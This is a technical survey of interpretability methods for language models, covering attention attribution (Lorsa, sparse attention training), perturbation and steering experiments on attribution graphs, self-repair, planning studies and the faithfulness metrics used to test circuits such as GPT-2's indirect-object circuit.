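Around a quarter of the learned heads correspond to computation that spans several original heads. One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", and its function is split almost equally between two original heads in the same layer. On the prompt "36+62=", three other Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

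Lorsa simplifies what heads copy more than where they attend. Performance dropped when He and colleagues gave each Lorsa head a smaller QK circuit, so they let groups of 64 or 128 heads share a full-sized one. In Pythia-160M, the 6,000 Lorsa heads in each layer share 96 QK circuits. In early attempts, they also failed to find Lorsa heads that feed into each other's queries or keys. Induction depends on this kind of link, since one head has to mark "Sally" as following "Aunt" before another can use that information.

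Many Lorsa heads are also never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that this is partly due to random initialization, which ignores the lower-dimensional subspace where attention outputs mostly lie. Initializing each group of Lorsa heads inside the subspaces that the corresponding original head uses led to fewer dead parameters and better reconstruction.

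Even a well-trained Lorsa is a second network, so its mechanistic faithfulness to the original model is still in question. Because its QK circuits don't simply copy the original ones, it can separate overlapping operations, but an explanation of where a Lorsa head attends may not explain where the model attends.

Open tools now include this approach, though support is still uneven. In February 2026, OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, announced "complete replacement models" on the page for its code library *Llamascopium*. These models combine transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa for attention. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia users could generate graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B. When a user selects an attention node, the interface lists the query-side and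 key-side features that contribute most to its attention, both singly and in pairs. CLT-Forge, a library released by Draye and colleagues in 2026, still freezes attention patterns, and its developers call attention attribution an important next step.

### Training attention to be sparse

The method they plan to use comes from Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, who changed the model instead of building a better description of it. They gave each attention weight a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss below a target:

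$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|A_{\ell}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau .$$

Here $|A_{\ell}|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. The target $\tau$ was slightly above the original loss (3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 versus 2.25 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo). After training, GPT-2 used 0.22 percent of its attention connections and OLMo used 0.44 percent. In GPT-2, that is far fewer than one connection per token in each head.

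The circuits became smaller too. On a task that required GPT-2 to repeat a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 percent of the sparse model's preference for the right letter, while in the original model it took 61 heads to reach the same share. Across the other tasks and models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2. To find which heads carry an edge, they compute its weight $E$, block one head $h$ and compute the weight again:

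$$E^{(h)} = E - E_{\text{without } h} .$$

This works on ordinary transcoder graphs, so the MLP edges stay linear. However, a route through two heads in sequence counts in full for both, so the head scores need not add up to the edge's value. To account for 90 percent of the head scores on an average edge, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the original and 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads. Analyzing one graph took minutes instead of hours because a closed connection has a score of exactly zero.

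Their main example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads account for 80 percent of the influence of "large" features on the "small" logit, compared with more than 40 in the original. The five operate in parallel, so double counting isn't a problem here. The result only partly matches the antonym case in Haiku, although Draye and colleagues say the two agree. In sparse GPT-2, the "opposite" features act mainly on the keys, and features for quoted or bracketed words drive the queries. In Haiku, by contrast, inhibiting "opposite" features on the query side made the model stop predicting the antonym.

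Sparse training also keeps the competition between positions, because the gates multiply the attention weights after the softmax. A position with a closed gate passes on no information but can still reduce the weight of every other position. The larger limitation is that the circuits belong to the retrained model, which may have learned a different way to do the same tasks even though its loss is close to the original's. Its circuits are therefore at best hypotheses about the original model.

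### Splitting the matrix itself

A trained dictionary isn't strictly necessary for explaining attention scores. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple products, and applied to $W_{QK}$ it gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{r} \sigma_r\,(x_q \cdot u_r)\,(v_r \cdot x_k),$$

where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are fixed directions and $\sigma_r$ is the weight of the pair. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 terms, compared with the thousands in a feature-by-feature expansion. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can also calculate how much each earlier component contributes to the two dot products.

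*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces parts of GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by analyzing how attention heads communicate, and reports redundant paths that earlier studies had missed. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), ACC++, a later method by Franco and colleagues, uses the singular value decomposition of QK matrices and needs only one forward pass per prompt. Such methods have no reconstruction error, but they take their directions from the matrix rather than from a search for interpretable concepts, so a single direction can mix several features.

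In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for human-interpretable parts of the query-key space. Their method uses contrasts between queries and keys to find small subspaces, and a head's score is high when the two tokens' features align within one of them. They tested it on a simplified model before applying it to language models.

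### What a few chosen prompts can establish

In the "Sally" experiment, changing a feature only in the QK circuit changed the answer. This shows that a graph with frozen attention can omit a feature that the answer depends on. A single prompt can refute a general claim, so more examples wouldn't make this conclusion much stronger.

But these cases can't show how often attention is the decisive step. Ameisen and colleagues chose their two prompts to illustrate a failure, and Kamath and colleagues returned to both and to the antonym prompt, where they already had a hypothesis. Neither group reports how often ordinary prompts have this problem, or how often QK attributions give a readable answer on them.

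The cases are also weak evidence about what a head does in general. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt being studied and expect them to have other roles elsewhere. The concordance heads appear in both the banana and addition examples, which is better evidence than another question about fruit would be, because the two prompts share so little content. Even so, a head that seems to check statements on two prompts may do something else on most text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining attention heads over the full range of data, which makes such labels easier to check.

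Comparing the heads found on different prompts can mislead in two ways. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into families, so a circuit from one prompt may describe only its own family. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found in experiments on a copying task that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, so two prompts with different lists of heads may share a mechanism. To find out, a researcher has to test whether the circuit from one prompt also works on the other.

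## Perturbation experiments on language models

To test an attribution graph, researchers use it to predict what will change when they suppress or boost a feature, then intervene on that feature in the original model and compare the result with the prediction. They test explanations of attention in much the same way.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes perturbation experiments on a prompt that seems to need two steps of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph therefore predicts that suppressing the "Dallas" features will weaken the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but not the "say a capital" features. The experiment confirmed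 this, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

How much a result like this supports the graph depends on the details of the intervention, because some predictions would come true even if the graph were wrong.

### Changing a feature that writes to several layers

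A per-layer transcoder feature writes to one MLP output, so an experimenter can change its contribution there and let the model run. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, and changing its contribution to all of them can count its effect twice.

Suppose the layer-2 MLP writes a signal of 1.0, and the layer-3 MLP reads that signal and writes half its value, for a total of 1.5. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) might represent both contributions with one feature that writes 1.0 at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3, so doubling the feature should give 3.0. But if the experimenter adds an extra 1.0 at layer 2, the layer-3 MLP writes 1.0 instead of 0.5, which already brings the total to 3.0. Adding the feature's extra 0.5 at layer 3 raises it to 3.5.

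Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, adjust the MLP outputs in that range by the change in the feature's contribution, and hold those outputs fixed, letting the model respond only after the range. In the example, they would set layer 2 to 2.0 and layer 3 to 1.0, for a total of 3.0.

Constrained patching has the drawback of blocking knock-on effects inside the patched range of layers. If the changed feature activates another feature there, the MLP outputs can't pass that activation on. The range also can't cover the whole model, because no MLP would be left to respond to the change.

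Iterative patching instead recomputes the features in the range as the change spreads. This includes knock-on effects, but only as the replacement model computes them, and errors cascade because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it is more precise.

### Predictions that can hardly fail

Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns frozen during their perturbation experiments, as they do in the graph. This makes a direct edge almost certain to pass. Suppose an experimenter multiplies the activation of feature $s$ by $M$, and the patched range ends where a later feature $t$ reads the residual stream. If the normalization denominators also stay the same, the pre-activation of $t$ changes by

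$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,E_{s\to t},$$

where $E_{s\to t}$ is the edge in the graph. With an edge of 0.6 and $M=-1$, the change is $-1.2$. The experiment adds the same decoder vectors to the stream, moves them with the same attention weights and reads them with the same encoder vector as the original edge calculation. It would give this result even if the model itself made no use of either feature.

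Perturbation experiments test an attribution graph mainly through effects further along a path. Suppose that, in the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A lowers B more or less automatically, but C and the word change as predicted only if the original model's layers pass the effect on. Lindsey and colleagues explain that this can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect path in the graph does not exist in the model. They regard the effect on the model's output as the most important evidence.

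A graph can be unfaithful even if it correctly predicts how an intervention changes the output. In Lange and colleagues' Boolean network, the CLT used lookup features to skip a step. Suppressing the active lookup feature in the first layer also removes the intermediate values that the network's second layer needs, so the answer changes as predicted. The mismatch between the graph and the network appears only when the experimenter changes an intermediate value separately.

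More specific predictions are less likely to come true by chance. In the graph for "36+59=", one path computes the last digit of the sum while another estimates its size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36", the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. If so, suppressing the final 9 in "59" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against overinterpreting the exact numbers. The experiment is stronger evidence for the two separate paths than for any account of what the last-digit path does when an input is missing.

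### Testing every feature on 20 prompts

A case study tests a few connections that the researchers found interesting. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on a sample of 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's graph influence on the logits best predicted the size of this change, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. This supports using graph influence to decide which nodes to keep.

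They also measured how each ablation affected later features. They patched each feature from the layer where it reads to two layers later, then recorded the proportional change in each downstream feature's activation. Across the 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between this change and graph influence was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. In three example graphs, few pairs of features had a large influence but almost no effect, or a large effect but almost no influence.

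This is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the strong connections, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Some downstream features read the residual stream within the patched range, where direct effects are nearly guaranteed. The comparison also ignores signs, because graph influence uses absolute values, so a pair of features could count as agreement even if one excited the other in the graph but inhibited it in the model. Because attention stayed frozen, the correlation doesn't measure how well the graph predicts the model's full response.

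### Comparing the responses of two models

A stricter test perturbs the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compares all of their activations. Ameisen and colleagues ran it on their 18-layer model. For each model, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones at every later layer. This gives a vector of changes, which we can call $p$ for the local replacement model and $q$ for the original. They compared the two with

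$$\cos(p,q)=\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{normalized error}=\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{\lVert q\rVert^2}.$$

One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, the normalized error would be $1-0.8^2=0.36$ even if $p$ had the best possible length. Most of the error at this stage therefore seems to come from the direction of the response rather than its size, although this is a rough calculation from averages.

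The two models then diverge. The predicted direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, while its predicted size can be very wrong after several layers. The size errors are worse for larger dictionaries, even though those dictionaries reconstruct the original activations better. So a lower reconstruction error on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a better prediction of how the model responds to a change.

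Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors come from normalization. In the original model, a perturbation that makes the residual stream longer also increases the number the next layer divides by. If the stream's length doubles, for example, the next layer receives everything in it at half strength. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number, so it passes on the full perturbation, and the discrepancy can grow at each layer. This would explain why directions are more accurate than sizes, but it doesn't obviously explain why larger dictionaries do worse.

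Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had cosine similarities close to those of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Their normalized error was lower than the CLT's one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over the following layers. The researchers think the CLT may benefit from its shorter paths, which give errors fewer chances to accumulate. If so, the shortcuts that can make a CLT skip a step in the model's computation may also help it predict effects many layers later.

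These results seem at odds with case studies in which predictions held across several steps. The discrepancy may arise partly because the case studies usually test only whether a group of features becomes more or less active and whether a word becomes more or less likely. Both can change as expected even if most of the predicted activation vector is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse".

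### Steering strength and the choice of layer

Setting a feature to zero can test whether it matters, but this often changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues therefore usually multiply the feature's activation by a negative number. On the acronym prompt that the model completes with "DAG", multiplying the "say _A" feature by $-1$ had a minor effect on the answer, while multiplying it by $-5$ had a visible one.

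Boosting features can also require unnatural strength. Lindsey and colleagues made Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms by suppressing its "antonym" features and adding "synonym" features from another prompt. They added the synonym features at six times their activation on that prompt, although the output switched at roughly four times in English, French and Chinese.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need this extra strength because their experiments capture each mechanism incompletely. For example, constrained patching leaves a feature's contributions to later layers unchanged, and error nodes may carry some of the same information. But a strong intervention can also take the model outside its normal range. If a feature affects the answer only at a strength of $-5$, the experiment shows that its direction can control the output, but not how much the feature contributed to the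 original answer. An answer that switches at a similar strength in three languages is better evidence of a shared mechanism than one that switches at a single hand-picked strength.

Researchers also choose the layer at which the patched range ends, usually by trying several and reporting the one with the largest effect. Trying several is reasonable because a range that ends too early misses some of the feature's contributions, and one that ends too late blocks its knock-on effects. But reporting the largest effect also favours the hypothesis under test.

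An attribution graph can constrain the choice of which layers to patch. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Their effect on "DAG" should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink as the patched range extends over those later features. Measuring the effect across all of these ranges tests the graph more strictly than reporting only the largest effect.

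### Grouping features into supernodes

Researchers usually group features with similar roles into supernodes and perturb the whole group rather than a single feature. For example, three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but they can be grouped when the model is forming an acronym because only the initial "D" matters. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the connections between their members.

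Grouping features makes small partial contributions visible, but it also affects the result. The "say D_" group contains six features and the "say _A" group only one, so the same multiplier produces perturbations of very different sizes. A successful test of a group doesn't show which of its features mattered.

Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried, such as clustering features by their decoder vectors, worked in every case. Lindsey and colleagues fix the labels and groups before they measure any perturbation, so they can't regroup the features to fit the outcome. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses a newer method that groups features by how they respond to prompts that vary a chosen concept. On two capital-city circuits, the resulting subgraphs averaged a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of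 0.83. These scores measure how much of the influence the selected features explain, so they don't show that the groups match units in the model.

### When later layers compensate

A perturbation can also have a small effect because the rest of the model compensates for it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

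One experiment compared two measures of importance for every attention and MLP layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its value from another prompt and let later layers respond. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it might be expected to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

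Later layers compensated when an attention layer was ablated. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer contributed more to the same answer. Late MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less when an ablated attention layer no longer raised it. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2 points to the answer's logit would seem to add only 0.6 in an ablation experiment.

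A small model shows why the total effect can mislead. Let the output be

$$y=x+f,$$

where $x$ normally equals some input $u$ and $f$ is a later component that responds to $x$. In one version, $f=-x$, so the later component always erases the earlier one and $y$ is always 0. In the other version, $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ if $x$ is missing, so $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero changes nothing in either version. Yet in the first, $x$ never affected the output, while in the second it supplied the whole output until the experimenter removed it.

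A weak ablation effect doesn't refute a strong edge in an attribution graph, because other components may compensate for the ablated one, which is called self-repair. The edge describes a contribution in the intact model, while the ablation measures the effect after any such compensation. But a researcher could use self-repair to excuse any failed prediction, so a claim of self-repair needs its own evidence, such as a backup component whose contribution rises after the ablation.

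Kamath and colleagues found some evidence of this kind with the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They had to steer many attention heads to stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", but when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. This fits their hypothesis that some later heads start attending to "Sally" when the usual ones stop, although they leave a detailed study for future work.

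Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in their 20-prompt tests, which removes this form of self-repair. Their results may therefore match the graphs more closely than results from the freely running model would.

McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers using factual prompts, and they list self-repair between features as an open question. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues rule out this explanation because the model they studied was trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) is a later study of the effect.

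### Planning, with conditions for failure

Perturbation experiments are more informative when researchers say beforehand what would count against their hypothesis. Hanna and Ameisen did this in their study of planning in Qwen-3 models. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output that word later on.
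- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write a context that prepares for the word.

A future word can be readable from a model's activations even when the model doesn't need to plan, as when it always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Forward planning can also occur without the planned word affecting the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas", but it would probably write "is" next whatever the capital was.

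Choosing the article before "accountant" is a simple case of backward planning, because the model has to write "an" before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen used a fixed rule to find features for the planned word. When they set these features to zero on prompts where the model had succeeded, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five on prompts where it had failed, the probability rose sharply. Neither change had much effect on prompts that called for the more common "a". As a control, they made the same changes to random features. Setting these to zero occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them did not improve it.

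Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen to test whether the "accountant" feature raises the logit for "an" directly, without any intermediate step. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as good, so the original effect depends largely on later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". This experiment isolates the indirect effects in a graph, which an ordinary test of direct edges can't confirm.

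Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it activates features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", before it starts the second line. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" features at that point made the line end in the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending.

In a similar experiment on Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme by multiplying them by $-3$ and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual activation. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary rhymes without steering. This is evidence that these models plan rhymes ahead.

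To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme on each. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found the rhyme more often after that line, but it found it about equally often after both. Steering had changed words in the middle of the line, so a researcher who looked only for changed wording could have mistaken the change for backward planning.

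The negative result is inconclusive. The rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number, and the researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error. They also found signs of planning over short phrases, such as "in the night", in the larger models. But the study shows that researchers can use attribution graphs to find a mechanism and still report that it fails a test.

### Which prompts become case studies

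Most published graphs are chosen more selectively. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their case studies as successes, and as a sample biased by what their tools can detect. Even among the poems they investigated, they found features for planned words in only about half. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the others or the cross-layer transcoder lacked the relevant features.

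The figure of a quarter is a rough impression of how often the researchers learned something, not of how often the graph was correct. An accurate graph may be too tangled to read, and being readable doesn't make a graph correct. The figure still limits what we can conclude from the successful perturbations. Lindsey and colleagues tried to choose each case before running its validation experiments, which prevents them from selecting cases by the results. But they had already selected prompts with graphs that made sense to them, so success on those prompts is little evidence about the other three quarters.

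The case studies work better as existence proofs, which is how Lindsey and colleagues present them. One well-tested example is enough to show that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, but not how often it does so.

### Graphs as a source of hypotheses

The usual defence of attribution graphs is that they don't have to be right every time. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues argue that mechanisms inside language models are often surprising and difficult to guess. A graph suggests a hypothesis, which researchers then test with an intervention or another targeted method, so on this view a wrong edge only leads to an unsuccessful experiment.

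The poetry example supports this argument. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end. In the graph, they instead found rhyme features at the line break before that line. When they steered these features at different tokens, the final word changed only when they steered at the line break. The experiment could have shown that the location in the graph was wrong.

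Other groups have reproduced some of the findings with their own tools and models. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, graphs for the small open model Gemma-2-2B show "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin", along with a shortcut that bypasses them. This makes it less likely that the two-step path is a peculiarity of Anthropic's dictionaries, although the replications use similar methods and may miss the same things.

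The defence is weaker when a graph omits a mechanism, because the graph then gives researchers no reason to test for it. Addition may be an example. Separate research has found evidence that models represent numbers as a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead break addition into lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits. Suppressing one of these features can confirm that it affects the answer, but the result wouldn't lead a researcher to look for a helix. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure.

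It is also unclear how much graphs improve on easier ways of generating hypotheses, such as reading many of a model's outputs or training simple classifiers on its activations. The joint report proposes measuring how long researchers using different tools take to explain a new behaviour correctly, but it gives no such measurements.

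## Tests of whole circuits: ablation scores, controls and stability

Perturbation experiments usually test one connection or path at a time. Researchers who propose a circuit make a broader claim, that a chosen set of parts accounts for a behaviour and the rest of the model contributes little to it. They test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the behaviour survives. However, the score depends heavily on how they ablate, and very different circuits can get the same score.

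### A score that hides cancellation

Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour averaged over many prompts, such as the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the behavioural faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the score of the intact model, $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers none of the behaviour gets 0, and one that matches the model gets 1.

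Suppose the model scores 3.0 and full ablation gives 0. A circuit that omits one head that adds 1 to the score and another that subtracts 1 still scores 3.0. Its faithfulness is therefore a perfect 1, even though each omitted head changes the model's score by a third.

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behavior with 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over when researchers knock out the regular ones.

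In the intact model, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one. The circuit's average difference was 0.46 smaller, or 87 percent of the model's. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the model, so it scored better on this measure even though those heads are known to matter.

The score also includes the contribution of parts of the model that the circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

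### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues add two criteria. To motivate the first, they imagine a model with two identical subcircuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same set of parts $K$ is missing from both:

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C,$$

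where $F$ is the average logit difference. If $K$ is the whole subcircuit that the researcher found, the circuit can no longer do anything, while the model still succeeds with the other copy. The test can therefore catch a missing backup.

A circuit with 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of similar heads, and sets found by a greedy search for the largest mismatch. On the first two kinds of set, the full circuit did well and the simpler circuit did clearly worse, which corrected the misleading ranking by faithfulness. But the greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09 logits for the full circuit, 87 percent of the model's logit difference, and similarly large ones for the simpler circuit.

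A completeness test doesn't necessarily detect the cancelling heads in the first example. If the heads' effects add up, the two omitted heads contribute $1 - 1 = 0$ whichever other heads are ablated, so the circuit and the model always get the same score. To find the omitted heads, a researcher has to ablate heads outside the circuit one at a time in the intact model. The score would fall to 2.0 for one and rise to 4.0 for the other.

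Minimality looks for padding. For every node $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference:

$$\left|F\big(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})\big) - F(C \setminus K)\right| \text{ is large for some } K .$$

Removing $K$ first gives redundant parts a fair test, since a backup matters only when the part it backs up is missing. Every head in the IOI circuit passed with a change of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. The standard is lenient because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head. A minimal circuit can also leave out most of the mechanism.

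Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict new mistakes. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating the right name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was only 0.4 percent. A circuit that only reproduces the original templates would not predict this. But they concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, so the result supports the role of repeated names more than the details of the 26 heads.

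### What replaces a missing part

Ablation has to put some value where a missing part's output used to be. Suppose a head writes 5 in some direction on every prompt, plus 1 or $-1$ depending on the name. The three common choices remove different things:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which removes both the constant 5 and the information about the name.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. If both kinds of name are equally common, this leaves the 5 and removes the information about the name.
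- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt. This leaves the 5 but may add a signal for a different name.

If the constant 5 makes later layers predict a name as the next word, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include whatever produces that constant. With mean or resample ablation, the circuit only has to select the right name.

Researchers also choose whether to ablate whole components or single edges, at which tokens, and how to average the results. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they retested the IOI circuit with different procedures, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ablating at every token instead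 of only at those the circuit specified also lowered the scores. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised them. The median score was well over 100 percent when they ablated edges at specific tokens, the procedure that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $1.75/2.05$, or 85 percent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 500, gives 288 percent. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave the IOI circuit substantially higher scores. With either method, errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel, just as two heads can. Scoring each prompt separately reveals this. The scores for the middle half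 of the IOI prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points.

Which edges belong to the true circuit depends on the kind of ablation, even in a network whose program is known. Miller and colleagues used a small transformer, compiled with Tracr, that computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it unchanged. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit but searched with resample ablation, and their search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, and tested single edges throughout, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

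Ablation can also fail to remove the behaviour. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that writes formulas to fit numerical data. When they resample-ablated all the components under study, the plus sign was still among the model's top three predictions 99 percent of the time. No circuit for addition could therefore pass their test of necessity, which requires the behaviour to disappear when the circuit is ablated. For the logarithm, one circuit found with mean ablation ranked the right symbol first on 66 percent of test equations, compared with 31 percent for the full model. Van Breda and Acar conclude that mean ablation, judged by accuracy, was the most reliable choice for their model, but it is doubtful that a circuit twice as accurate as the model describes how the model does the task.

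### Testing what each part carries

Ablation tests which parts belong in a circuit, but not whether the researcher has described them correctly. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the description too. The researcher first states which properties of the input each part depends on, then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another prompt that shares those properties. If the description is right, the output should barely change.

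Wang and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind. They thought that the heads that detect a repeated name encode where the name first occurred, not which name it is. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had a different name in the same position had less than 8 percent of the effect of patching the heads that use those outputs. Changing the position signal had at least 88 percent of that effect. If the heads had mainly encoded the name, the first replacement would have had a large effect.

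Full causal scrubbing separates every path from input to output and makes the replacements along each one. Miller and colleagues call it rigorous but often intractable, because a deep model has too many paths. It also can't reject a hypothesis for being vague. If a researcher claims that every detail of the prompt matters to every part, the only permitted replacement comes from the same prompt, so the output can't change.

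### Circuits under statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the criteria for a circuit into three strict statistical tests.

The equivalence test compares the task scores of the circuit and the model on each prompt. A circuit passes if it scores higher than the model on half the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points, so one that consistently scores lower fails. But the test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

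The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still statistically related to the intact model's. If they are, information about the task survives outside the circuit, so the test can detect a backup component that the circuit leaves out. It would not detect two omitted heads whose effects cancel on every prompt.

To test minimality, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from one of them. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't have a larger effect than most of these random removals. The test assumes that the added paths are irrelevant, and it doesn't detect missing edges.

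Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and for completing a date range in GPT-2 small passed none. About half the edges in the date-range circuit and 20 percent of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

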